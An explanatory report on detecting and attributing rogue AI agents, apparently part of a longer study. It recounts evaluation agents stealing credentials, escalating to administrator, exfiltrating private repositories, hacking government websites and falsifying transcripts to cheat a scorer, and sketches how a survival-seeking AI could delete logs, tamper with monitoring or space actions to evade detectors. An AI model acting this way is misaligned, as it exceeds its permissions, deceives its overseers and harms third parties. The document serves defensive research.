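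Hugging Face had only evicted the agents, and OpenAI was still running similar ones. On 19 July, agents in a separate evaluation found a signing key and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to make themselves administrators again. These agents ran on a different model from the agents that had attacked Hugging Face, so access had passed between models through leftover files. A defender who had tracked only running agents, or only the original model, would have missed this transfer.

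In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders removed what they had found in the company's systems. They shut down six pods (groups of containers, the isolated units in which programs run) that the agents had created, disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that served as message boards, and deleted 22 administrator accounts. They also blocked ExploitGym from starting, cut the research environment's outbound connections and eventually removed Artifactory from it. They rebuilt the compromised systems, as responders at Hugging Face did.

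By 23 July, OpenAI staff reported that they had shut down every workload using the family of research models behind most of the attack and had locked down the weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 28 July it announced that it had deactivated and encrypted that model. The announcement did not cover the rest of the family, and on 29 July OpenAI shut down one more checkpoint (a saved version of a model) from that family, which had seen little use. Although OpenAI had full control of its own computers, it took more than a week after the alert to find and stop every version that it wanted to stop.

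### Who supplied which capacity

People supplied most of the planning in the response and took nearly all of the consequential actions:

| Step | Who or what did it | Capacity involved |
|---|---|---|
| Raising OpenAI's alerts (27 June, 5 and 19 July) | Fixed rules in monitoring software | Simple persistence |
| Letting the evaluation continue (27 June) | People | Planning, but little persistence afterwards |
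| Taking Artifactory offline and rebuilding it (5–6 July) | People | Planning; action by people |
| Sorting Hugging Face's security signals | Bounded tool | Simple persistence |
| Closing the entry point and cutting network access (by 13 July) | People | Planning; action by people |
| Reconstructing the attack (by 16 July) | Bounded tool, which may have chosen some of its own steps | Perhaps some planning |
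| Linking the two investigations (20 July) | People | Persistence, through records |
| Stopping runs and removing pods, repositories and accounts (19–20 July) | People | Planning; action by people |
| Blocking new ExploitGym runs (20 July) | Fixed rule that people introduced | Pre-authorised action |
| Finding and stopping the remaining models (to 29 July) | People | Persistence; action by people |

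OpenAI has not explained exactly how its monitoring software decides when to raise an alert. Even if the software uses AI, it only notifies people, so it does not need to plan or act. The responders may also have used scripts or AI assistants that the companies have not mentioned. But the published evidence shows no defending AI making a consequential change on its own initiative.

Both companies nevertheless conclude that defenders need more AI. Hugging Face wants it to keep pace with attackers that operate at machine speed. OpenAI warns that organisations should no longer assume a sophisticated attack needs continuous human direction, and calls for AI "red teams" that continuously attack a company's own systems to find weaknesses.

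Most of OpenAI's fixes for the problems in its own response don't require a defending agent. It is building a way to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, and clarifying who may order a halt. It has also told responders to pause any activity they cannot clear within 30 minutes of an alert. Other measures include decoys that expose intruders and several independent layers of security, so that no single failure lets an agent through. SANS also recommends decoys and agreeing in advance who may shut an agent down. These measures address what went wrong, since in June the staff had enough information to stop the run and chose not to.

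The case is therefore evidence against the claim that interdiction always requires an AI agent, because people with bounded tools and fixed rules completed all four stages. It is less clear whether they did so soon enough, since by the time they succeeded, the agents had taken credentials, copied private data and downloaded four of Hugging Face's private code repositories. But much of the delay came from a poor decision, a missing page and companies that had not yet shared what they knew, and a defender could correct all of these without giving an AI more autonomy.

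### Why a harder case could differ

OpenAI held the models' weights and ran the models on its own computers, so it could stop the agents by ending their runs, even without tracing every account or web service they had used. It also wanted them stopped, and it shared evidence with Hugging Face as soon as it recognised the connection. Hugging Face alone could remove the agents from its systems but could not stop them from running. If the agents had copied their weights to machines elsewhere, or if an operator had released them deliberately, the defenders could not have stopped them this way, and pursuit would have mattered far more.

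The agents were also trying to cheat on a test, not to survive. They tried to hide things, mainly from the scorer. The METR and Redwood reviewers found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, always on a small scale, while OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. The agents were somewhat careful with other people's systems. Forlini quotes Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face as saying that they made every potentially destructive request to the company's cloud services in a mode that only simulates the result.

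With the same access, an AI trying to survive might instead have deleted the logs that Hugging Face used to reconstruct the attack, or used the stolen sensor credentials to interfere with OpenAI's monitoring. It might also have hidden the signing key somewhere less obvious than a readable cache, so that it could use the key after the defenders believed they had finished.

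## Detection: noticing that a rogue AI is active

In the July 2026 case, OpenAI and Hugging Face had both recorded the agents' activity before anyone acted on the records, so recording activity is not enough to detect a rogue AI. A defender also has to score events by how suspicious they are, group related suspicious events, and get a person to decide that something is wrong.

### From records to a decision

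In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested these steps in a simulated company modelled on what Google has published about its systems. The company has 200 staff, 35 kinds of log and about 415,000 recorded events a day. Canale hid 26 types of attack among harmless activity that resembles them.

Log records first have to carry identifiers that connect them. In one kind of attack, the attacker uses a stolen login session to get a credential for the company's production systems, and eventually a program there reads data it should not. Each step appears in a different log, and none is conclusive alone. The simulation logs everything, which few real companies do, so Canale treats the simulation's good results as best cases.

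The simplest way to score events is to compare each one with a list of known bad patterns. This method found 73 per cent of the attacks but also raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, it found only 1 per cent of the attacks.

Grouping signals helps much more. Canale's software keeps a risk score *r* between 0 and 1 for each person, machine or program, and a new signal of weight *w* raises it to 1 − (1 − *r*)(1 − *w*). Two signals of weight 0.5 close together bring the score to 0.75, which is above the alert threshold of 0.7. But the score halves every six hours. If the same two signals come twelve hours apart, the first has faded to 0.125 when the second arrives, and the total reaches only about 0.56. An intruder that spaces out its actions could therefore stay below the threshold. When the software also passed part of each score on to linked machines and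 people, it found 81 per cent of the attacks that crossed several systems, up from 62 per cent, with no more than ten false alarms a day.

This kind of detection doesn't require a system that plans, because the software repeats the same calculation for every event. The main limit is how many alerts people can read carefully. When Canale made the simulated company ten times larger, the share of attacks detected with at most ten false alarms a day fell by half.

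### Where the signs appear

A rogue AI leaves the most detailed signs on the computers and networks it uses or attacks, where the owner can see logins, running programs and traffic. But the owner has to be looking, and other defenders usually cannot see these records.

Model providers are better placed to notice an agent that depends on their models, because every step of its reasoning passes through their servers. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026) calls this the most reliable structural detection point available, since a few cloud companies run most frontier models. A provider may also be able to read the model's reasoning, although *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that several properties that make this oversight possible are weakening. Providers cannot detect a rogue AI this way if it runs its own weights on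 its own hardware, because it sends them no data.

Cloud companies and banks may see unusual bills for computing power or unusual purchases of it, like the four unexplained machines on the supplier's invoice in the haulage case. But experts told Bollinger and colleagues that a rogue agent's use of computing is hard to distinguish from legitimate automated traffic.

Bollinger and colleagues wanted to know how much an outsider could detect from open sources, without access to any company's internal systems. They reviewed the literature and interviewed 14 practitioners from fields such as AI security, cybersecurity operations and human rights investigations. They considered two kinds of rogue AI: an agent that escapes and acquires resources, and one that an institution has deployed legitimately but that goes beyond its intended role. The study lists 12 observable traces and gives priority to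 three methods:

- collecting conversations with AI systems that users have published
- searching public records of internet addresses and security certificates for unexpected connections or copies, and watching traffic to model providers
- comparing what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already used the first method to examine more than 183,000 published transcripts, and identified 698 credible incidents related to scheming between October 2025 and March 2026. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over the period, though part of the rise could come from people using agents more and sharing more of what the agents do. The transcripts show systems ignoring instructions or deceiving users, which falls short of an AI operating on the internet outside anyone's control.

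The study concludes that open-source detection is partly feasible, but that it cannot detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence on its own. This may overstate the feasibility of the second method, detecting unexpected connections and copies. Bollinger and colleagues say that none of the three methods depends on help from leading AI developers, but they also say that cloud companies and model vendors are the ones who can see the relevant traffic. They rate the second method's feasibility as low unless regulators give access to the data.

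When the study appeared in June 2026, there was no confirmed real incident on which to test its methods, but agents had been leaving traces in public records for months. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, published by the AI research organisation Transluce, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched the public records of a service that scans web addresses for threats. They found tens of thousands of queries that apparently came from agents, which had been using the scanner to fetch pages they could not reach directly. The activity went back to at least 6 March, with weaker evidence from November 2025.

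The agents tried three times to hack a public data provider after ordinary requests for data failed. Cable and colleagues used shared targets, tactics and timing to link two of these attempts to a group of agents that OpenAI had already acknowledged. Their follow-up, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), also describes failed attempts on the US Department of Education and Canada's national library and archives. In another outside investigation, the forensics company Asymmetric Security found within days that agents had taken data from 55 websites, according to *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites* (Smalley, 2026).

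Outsiders can therefore detect rogue agents from public records, at least when the agents use services that publish their logs. But these investigators found most of the activity months after it happened, and an agent trying to stay hidden could have avoided such services.

### Why most alerts are false

All these sources contain far more harmless than hostile activity. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) showed that, because of this imbalance, the false alarm rate limits how well an intrusion detector can perform.

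Suppose that one event in 100,000 is hostile, and that a detector flags 90 per cent of hostile events and 0.1 per cent of harmless ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alert is real:

P(hostile | alert) = (0.9 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.009

In a million events, ten are hostile and the detector flags nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless events, so only nine of roughly 1,009 alerts, or 0.9 per cent, point to hostile events.

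Catching every hostile event would barely raise the share of alerts that are real, to 1 per cent. Cutting false alarms to a tenth instead would raise it to about 8 per cent. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could flag no more than one harmless event in about 110,000. A defender can accept missing some hostile events to reach that rate, because a rogue AI usually produces many and recognising one may be enough to start an investigation.

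A second check can reduce false alerts to a level that is very hard for a single detector to reach. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, it passes about eight of the nine real alerts and only one of the 1,000 false ones. About 89 per cent of the remaining alerts are then real, but the two checks together miss 19 per cent of hostile events.

This works only if the second check does not repeat the first one's mistakes. If it also flags half of the harmless events that the first check flagged, about 500 false alarms remain and fewer than 2 per cent of the alerts are real. Checks that use different evidence are more likely to be independent. In the haulage case, the invoice and the network log could each be misleading, but probably not for the same reason. Two language models that read the same log entry could easily make the same mistake.

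The defender could also wait for further evidence before responding. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such "waiting-time policies" because acting on every signal is costly when intruders are rare, while ignoring them makes the detector useless. Waiting also gives a rogue AI more time to act.

### Language models as a second check

Security teams *triage* alerts by closing each one or passing it on for investigation. Language models are obvious candidates for this work because they can process many kinds of records and do not tire.

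In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90 per cent of the false alarms it was given, but also 31 to 44 per cent of the attacks. If those rates applied to the 1,009 alerts above, analysts would have about 100 false alarms and five or six real alerts left to read, and would miss three or four real ones. The model removed more attacks when attackers wrote an innocent explanation into a field they controlled, and a rogue AI could presumably write convincing explanations.

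More training did not reliably help. Canale took a small model that had already learned from labelled alerts and trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Before this extra training, the model wrongly closed 36 per cent of attack alerts of unfamiliar types. Afterwards, it wrongly closed between 43 and 86 per cent of them across six runs.

Limiting the model's authority worked better. In the final design, fixed rules send every high-risk alert straight to an analyst, and the model may close other alerts only if it is very confident. With Google's Gemini 4 in this role, the whole system kept 61 per cent of the attacks at 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to its judgement. In three new simulated worlds, the system kept 57 per cent, and the model dismissed four attacks. The system detected only 17 per cent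 of attacks of the types that Canale had held back while tuning it. This figure is probably the most relevant to a rogue AI, which may behave in ways that nobody has tuned a detector for.

Other tests suggest that detection depends heavily on how a model investigates. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of company logs containing a multi-stage attack. They gave language models 1,247 alerts, 225 of them related to the attack, and let the models search the logs for more evidence. The models missed between 40.4 and 70.2 per cent of the attack alerts across five common ways of organising the work.

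The models often treated an empty search as evidence that nothing was wrong. In four of the five approaches, they dismissed at least 88 per cent of the attack alerts for which their searches returned no records. Asking a model to review its own work made its decisions worse. One form of review corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 right ones wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work among several copies of a model. Some gathered evidence and proposed a decision, another challenged it from a separate context, and a judge made the final decision. The judge needed stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. The system missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts and sent 18.4 per cent of all alerts to analysts, including about a dozen false ones.

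That is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it looks. Two rules about web-server errors had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A fixed instruction to pass on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed 2.2 per cent of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, though a defender would have had to know beforehand which rules to choose.

Results from small, balanced tests need even more caution. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 judged 98 of 100 alerts correctly, but half of those alerts were real. It recognised 96 per cent of the real alerts and made no mistakes on the 50 harmless ones, but 50 is too few to rule out a 2 per cent error rate on harmless alerts. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of the harmless alerts among the 1,009 in the earlier example, fewer than a third of the alerts it passed on would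 be real.

### Decoys

A decoy addresses the base-rate problem by creating a place where harmless activity is rare. Suppose the haulage company had put a false password in its old configuration file. No employee would have a reason to use it, so an alert would almost certainly mean that someone or something had been searching for passwords. The stray agent would have triggered the alert on its first move, and the decoy needs only a fixed rule to work.

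Decoys on the public internet are less selective because automated attacks hit them constantly. In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) tried to pick out AI agents from this traffic for Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They set up deliberately vulnerable servers (honeypots) at ten internet addresses in various countries. They hid instructions for a language model, such as a request to run a made-up command, in the servers' login messages, files and command outputs.

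An ordinary attack program would not understand the instruction. A person could follow it but would need several seconds to read it and type a reply, while the researchers' test agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds. An attacker that followed the instruction and replied quickly was therefore probably an AI agent.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents. At least one of the eight may have been a person, since it often took more than ten seconds between commands. The count is now old, so it is weak evidence of how many agents attack servers today. It may also have been too low at the time, because an agent that ignored the hidden instructions would have looked like an ordinary program.

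More recent decoys adapt to the intruder. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) describes one that adds false files and services to suit what the agent has done so far. It also cites work in which attacking agents skip machines they suspect are honeypots. A rogue AI that expects decoys might therefore avoid them, but it would also have to pass up some real opportunities.

### Hunting for an intruder that looks normal

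Scoring works when hostile activity differs from ordinary activity in a way that somebody has anticipated. Otherwise, a defender has to search for the threat. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) defines *threat hunting* as a proactive search, guided by hypotheses, for threats that evade automated detection.

Suppose the stray agent had moved to a machine that the supplier already rented but rarely used. The invoice would look normal. The agent would still need a language model, so an engineer might use a tool to list every machine that sends requests to one. If all of those machines are allowed to, the engineer might then ask which are busy when no one is using them. A bounded tool can answer both questions, but the engineer does the planning by thinking of the second question after the first fails to identify the agent.

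An AI agent could ask the questions instead, but recent results give little reason to rely on one alone. In *APTInvestBench*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models unverified leads about intrusions and 370 cases to investigate, which were based on reconstructions of reported attacks and varied in which logs had survived. On average, the agents found sufficient evidence for 44.3 per cent of the attack actions that the available logs could establish, but cited enough of it in their reports to support only 25 per cent. The habit Tsegai and colleagues observed, of treating an empty search as proof that nothing is wrong, would be especially damaging in a hunt, where most searches find nothing.

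These studies do not compare agents with people who direct tools, and people might do no better on the same cases. Agents can clearly test more hypotheses. An agent could test hundreds overnight, while an engineer working alone might test ten. But the engineer could ask a tool for a hundred hypotheses, discard the implausible ones and run the searches for the rest as a batch. The searches only read records, so nobody needs to approve them one at a time, and running them on a copy of the logs reduces the risk of alerting the intruder.

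The engineer would lose this advantage if each answer changed the next question and the intruder kept changing its behaviour. A hunt might then need hundreds of sequential steps, with too little time for a person to think about each one.

Hunting also requires a long memory. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a test of whether language models can find a malicious insider, the models look for clues in 51 days of raw records through a moving seven-day window. In a real hunt with such a window, a clue from the first week would be out of view by the third unless someone had written it down.

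### How the Australian intrusions came to light

The intrusions into Australian government websites in June 2026 show how long a rogue agent's activity can go unrecognised even when records of it exist. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records.

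Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of the breach from OpenAI, which had found it while reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" and had documented it by 12 August. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) reports that the Hugging Face incident prompted this review, which was in effect a hunt. The evidence had been in OpenAI's records for almost eight weeks, but the company needed a reason to search them for this kind of behaviour.

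OpenAI then took another four weeks to tell the agency. On 10 September it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, which staff checked once a day. They saw the message almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

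Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the intrusions on the day that Cable and colleagues published their findings. The researchers had independently found attempts to hack the Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed.

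A better detector at OpenAI or Services Australia might have shortened the first eight weeks, but it would not have shortened the following month, when OpenAI knew about the breach and the victim did not. In many recent incidents, by contrast, the AI company learned what its agents had done only when the target told it, according to *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle for control* (Siew, 2026).

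### Grades for detection

Detection needs *persistence*, but people or fixed rules can supply it. A slow intruder may leave clues weeks apart, but an archive can keep the records, and a case file can keep the hunters' ideas and failed searches. The archive has to be out of the rogue AI's reach and go back far enough. In the Australian case, a one-month retention limit would have erased the evidence before anyone looked for it.

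*Open-ended planning* is *not needed* for scoring events, grouping alerts or watching decoys. For hunting it is *needed but suppliable by people*, who can form the hypotheses and leave the searching to tools. The grade for hunting is less certain because it assumes the intruder does not change its disguise faster than people can form new hypotheses. The agents in the 2026 incidents did not force defenders to keep up with such rapid changes.

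*Autonomous action* is *not needed* for detection, which mostly means reading records. A tool can rank alerts without closing any, and people can read down the list as far as their time allows. If there are too many alerts for that, fixed rules can specify which ones the tool may close by itself.

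## Attribution: establishing what the system is and who runs it

After detecting a rogue AI, defenders have to work out which machines it runs on, which model it uses, who operates it, and who is legally or politically responsible for it. Different people may know the answers. In the haulage case, the supplier, the model's provider and the haulage company together knew enough to stop the agent, although a legal dispute over who should pay the supplier's bill might last months.

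*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels. At the technical level, investigators ask how an intrusion worked; at the operational level, what kind of operation it was and what sort of attacker could have mounted it; and at the strategic level, who was behind it and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from the technical level to the strategic one, because investigators can learn from a log how an intruder got in, but rarely why.

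Finding the machines is a technical problem, while naming the operator and assigning responsibility are strategic ones. Identifying the model is also mostly technical, but it describes the attacker too, which software seldom did when Rid and Buchanan were writing about human hackers. A defender can therefore often be more confident about what to shut down than about who is responsible.

### When nobody operates the system

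Rid and Buchanan place attribution at the core of deterrence, because a state that cannot name its attackers cannot credibly threaten to punish them. Deterrence is largely irrelevant when the AI has no human operator. The prospect of liability may still make developers and users more careful, but assigning it can wait until the rogue AI has stopped. Defenders first need to find the machines and the people who can help, such as a provider who can cancel a key. Legal responsibility becomes urgent only if somebody refuses to help, because the defenders then need to know which court or government can compel that person.

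Some traditional clues also lose their value. When US prosecutors indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking in 2014, their evidence included control servers that were active during Shanghai business hours and inactive at lunchtime. An AI agent doesn't need to keep working hours, and the language of its notes may reveal little about where anyone behind it lives.

Publishing the findings also risks alerting the AI. Rid and Buchanan favour openness because it lets outsiders check the evidence and protect their own networks. But they report that the operators of Careto, a Spanish-language spying campaign, dismantled it within an hour of the security company Kaspersky exposing it. That might satisfy a victim who only wants the spying to end, but if a rogue AI reacted to publicity by moving elsewhere, the defenders would have to find it again. They therefore have reason to share details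 privately until they are ready to shut it down.

### Why governments want to know first

A government may be unable to choose a response until it knows whether anyone is in charge of the AI. This became clear in the two-hour RAND crisis exercise, which Smith and colleagues ran four times over two months from spring 2025. Of the 50 people who played senior US officials, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

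In the first half, they learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but not who had launched it. They considered three main possibilities, each of which called for a different policy towards China:

- If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
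- If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition that included China.
- If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China at once to lock down networks and stop it spreading.

The United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking it to cooperate closely. Participants in all four runs therefore suggested investing in rapid attribution, to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

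The exercise is weak evidence of how often attribution would matter, because its designers withheld the attacker's identity and invited participants to discuss it. It is better evidence of why attribution matters, since participants reasoned that a mistake about the attacker could make the response actively harmful. They also found some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. A defender can start on these before attribution is complete.

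The participants also needed information about the AI's behaviour that better analysis would not have given them, and they noted that the government would depend on the owners of affected networks for it.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

A model provider can be in a much better position than a government or a victim to identify an AI system and who runs it. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into companies and government agencies. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions, according to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

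The AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, at times carrying out several operations per second. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one typical sequence, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness and preparing to exploit it, and an operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the attack. The operators were still in control, so the AI was a weapon rather than a rogue AI. The victims' logs would not have shown that people were in control, because the operators gave their instructions through Anthropic's service.

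Anthropic investigated for ten days through the accounts on its own service. It banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude extensively to analyse the data, a task a bounded tool can do. They had good reason to check the results, because Claude had often overstated its findings to the attackers and sometimes invented data.

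Anthropic needed less inference for this kind of attribution than a victim would have, because it already held the account records. Its attribution of the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group is harder to assess, because its public account describes the attack in detail but presents no evidence for the link to the state. The bans did not depend on that link. Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, so it would have missed any work the group did with another company's model.

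### Weighing clues

A defender without such records has to infer the answer from clues. Suppose the supplier in the haulage case cannot trace the access key, and a hundred customers have agents that could have reached its account. If each customer is equally likely to have lost control of an agent, the odds that the stray agent belongs to the haulage company are 1 to 99.

A clue changes these odds according to its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of seeing the clue if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. The engineer finds three clues, all of which would certainly appear if the agent belonged to the haulage company:

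- The agent runs on the model that the haulage company uses. One in ten of the other customers use it too, so the ratio is 10.
- It names its files in the haulage company's style, which one in 20 of the others share, for a ratio of 20.
- It appeared within an hour of the haulage company changing its agent's instructions. One in five of the others made a similar change in that hour, so the ratio is 5.

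If the clues are independent, the engineer can multiply the ratios:

(1 ÷ 99) × 10 × 20 × 5 = 1000 ÷ 99 ≈ 10.1

Odds of about 10 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1000 ÷ 1099, or 91 per cent.

But somebody who released the agent deliberately could have picked the same model, copied the file names and waited for the right hour. If each clue would therefore appear half the time even when the haulage company was not involved, each ratio falls to 2, the odds fall to 8 to 99, and the probability falls to about 7 per cent. Even that may be too high, because someone framing the company would probably plant all three clues together. In that case, the three clues count for no more than a single clue with a ratio of 2, and the probability is about 2 per cent.

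AI has made behavioural clues easier to plant. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) instructed AI agents to imitate five known hacking groups, most of them linked to Russian, Chinese or North Korean intelligence services. In the ten experiments where the agents took over a simulated company network, 55 to 80 per cent of the techniques they used appeared in the published profile of the group they were imitating. This does not show that an experienced analyst would have been fooled, and some of the overlap might have arisen without any imitation, since hacking groups share many techniques.

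Attackers who use the same model may start to behave alike, even if none of them is trying to deceive investigators. In eight of the same ten experiments, the agents turned the defenders' own management software into a channel for controlling the machines, although none of the profiles called for it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) also concludes that an operation's sophistication no longer reliably indicates who is behind it, because lone individuals can now run campaigns that used to require many skilled people.

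A bounded tool can do the reasoning in the haulage example. It can list the suspects, suggest a ratio for each clue, look for clues that depend on one another and calculate the result.

Choosing the ratios is the hard part. Rid and Buchanan warn that mathematical models of cyber conflict can create false precision, and they argue that no technical routine can "fully automate attribution". Balassone and colleagues also cite research in which language models produced inconsistent and overconfident attributions. These are good reasons to have people check a tool's assumptions, but an agent would have to make the same assumptions. The engineer can at least rerun the calculation with more pessimistic ratios. A fall from 91 to 7 per cent would show that the case against the haulage company depends on whether someone could have planted the clues.

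### Fingerprinting the model

Researchers have also looked for clues that are harder to fake, such as a model's fingerprint, which *AdaptPrint* (2026) defines as a signature that distinguishes the model from others. A fingerprint usually comes from the model's own characteristics, whereas a *watermark* is a signal added deliberately. Some fingerprinting methods inspect the model's weights, and others need only its answers to questions. A defender under attack usually has neither the weights nor such answers, and sees only the agent's requests and commands.

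*Say Shibboleth* gets round this with decoy services that an agent must interact with before it can collect something valuable, such as a set of passwords. One decoy asks the agent to name its model and write several short work records. The researchers use the first plausible name the agent gives, and if there is none, they compare its writing with samples from known models. This identified the right model out of 15 in 90 to 92 per cent of runs. A separate decoy identified the agent's harness, the software that connects the model to its tools, in 92 per cent of runs. It distinguished between four harnesses using differences such as how long each one waits for a slow reply.

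Most correct identifications came from agents giving their real names. Writing style alone identified the right model in only 36 to 54 per cent of runs, compared with about 7 per cent for random guessing. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the names became unreliable, but the writing was still useful evidence. The 36 to 54 per cent range is therefore a better guide to a defender's chances of identifying a rogue AI that hides its identity.

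A method that identifies the right model half the time can still be valuable. If its mistakes are spread evenly over the other 14 models, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 14), or 14. But identifying the model is only indirect evidence of who operates it. In the haulage example, even complete certainty about the model gives a ratio of only 10 for the company, because a tenth of the other customers use the same model.

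The rogue AI might also run on a modified version of a known model. *SetPrint* (Han, Kang et al., 2026) tests for this by making small changes to a set of questions and checking whether the suspect model's answers shift in the same way as the original's. On a standard benchmark, it consistently outperformed earlier methods that also require no training. The method works only if the defender can question the suspect model, for instance by running a captured copy.

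Other tools can link incidents without naming anyone. In *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, Park, Choi and colleagues (2026) consider an attacker who targets several of an organisation's AI agents at different times, so that each attack looks isolated. Their software compares the sessions by writing style and by the order in which the agents used their tools. Given one pair of sessions from the same campaign and one unrelated pair, it scores the related pair higher about 82 per cent of the time. Language models asked to judge the same sessions did little better than chance. The software applies fixed weights and takes no action, so it is a bounded tool. It is accurate enough to suggest where an investigator should look next, but hardly accurate enough to justify an accusation. The tests did not include attackers who can see their scores and adjust to them.

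### Giving agents identifiers

Attribution would be easier if agents carried identification from the start. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposes identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) would give each running instance of a system its own identifier, which a document describing the whole system cannot do. According to *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), identifiers could also connect an agent to the sub-agents it creates and let defenders act against the agent causing harm.

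An identifier has to make sense to whoever finds it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which work only within one domain, from global ones, which anyone on the internet can refer to. The access key in the haulage case was effectively local, because only the model's provider could tell whose it was. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) favours identifiers that cryptography makes unique without a central issuer. It also describes partial identifiers, such as a version number, which narrow the search but which many agents may share.

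Work on identifiers is still mostly about design, whereas researchers have already tested fingerprints on attacking agents. Identifiers would probably help most with accidents. If the haulage company's agent had presented a global identifier when it accessed the supplier's account, the engineer could have looked up its owner on the first morning. An agent that wanted to hide could drop its identifier or steal another one, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* acknowledges the risk of theft. Services could refuse agents without identifiers, but this is difficult for a service that must also accept ordinary software, which has none.

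### Obtaining the evidence

Attribution also involves deciding what evidence to look for and obtaining it, and finding one good source can help far more than reasoning better about poor ones. At 7 per cent, the supplier's engineer could look for a fourth clue of the same kind, but with a likelihood ratio of 2 it would raise the probability only to 14 per cent. If the engineer instead found a billing record of a kind that would wrongly point to the haulage company once in a thousand times, the probability would rise to about 99 per cent.

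Choosing sources of evidence requires open-ended planning, because nobody can list all the useful ones in advance. Rid and Buchanan describe how US investigators traced a series of intrusions into government networks that came to light in 1998. The investigators began with digital evidence, then added intercepted communications and human informants. They also studied old overhead images of suspected buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. People thought of these sources without a tool, though a tool could have suggested some of them.

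The next step is often to ask a provider for its records. Rid and Buchanan note that when attackers rent servers, the hosting company may have registration details and logs. A tool can work out which company to contact and draft the request. Somebody at the provider still has to decide whether the request is genuine and whether the company may share a customer's data. In the July 2026 case, an exchange of this kind between OpenAI and Hugging Face identified the operator.

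If the provider refuses, the defenders may need a court order. A tool can help them decide which country's courts to use and what evidence to present, but a person or organisation with legal standing has to apply for the order, and a judge has to grant it. Giving the defender's AI more autonomy would not let it do either.

Entering somebody else's computer to look for evidence is the step that most resembles the work of an AI agent, because it may require improvising, perhaps quickly, inside an unfamiliar system. *Say Shibboleth* describes an existing technique that plants booby-trapped files in a decoy and identifies the attacker by running code on the attacker's machine. It cautions that such methods can count as "hack-back", a counter-intrusion by the victim, and are therefore not generally usable. A rogue AI makes the problem worse, because the machine it runs on may belong to an innocent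 third party, as in the haulage case.

The machine's owner can give the defenders access by granting permission or copying the disk. Otherwise the defenders need a police force or another public body with the legal power to enter. That body could let an AI agent conduct the search within limits officials had approved, so the need for legal authority does not rule out autonomous action. Officials could also direct the search themselves with ordinary forensic tools, unless the evidence was disappearing too fast for them to keep up.

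### Grades for attribution

*Persistence* is needed, but people can supply it. A request for records may take days and a court order much longer, so someone has to follow up on unanswered requests. In the meantime, a fixed rule can preserve the evidence by copying logs and disks as soon as an alert arrives.

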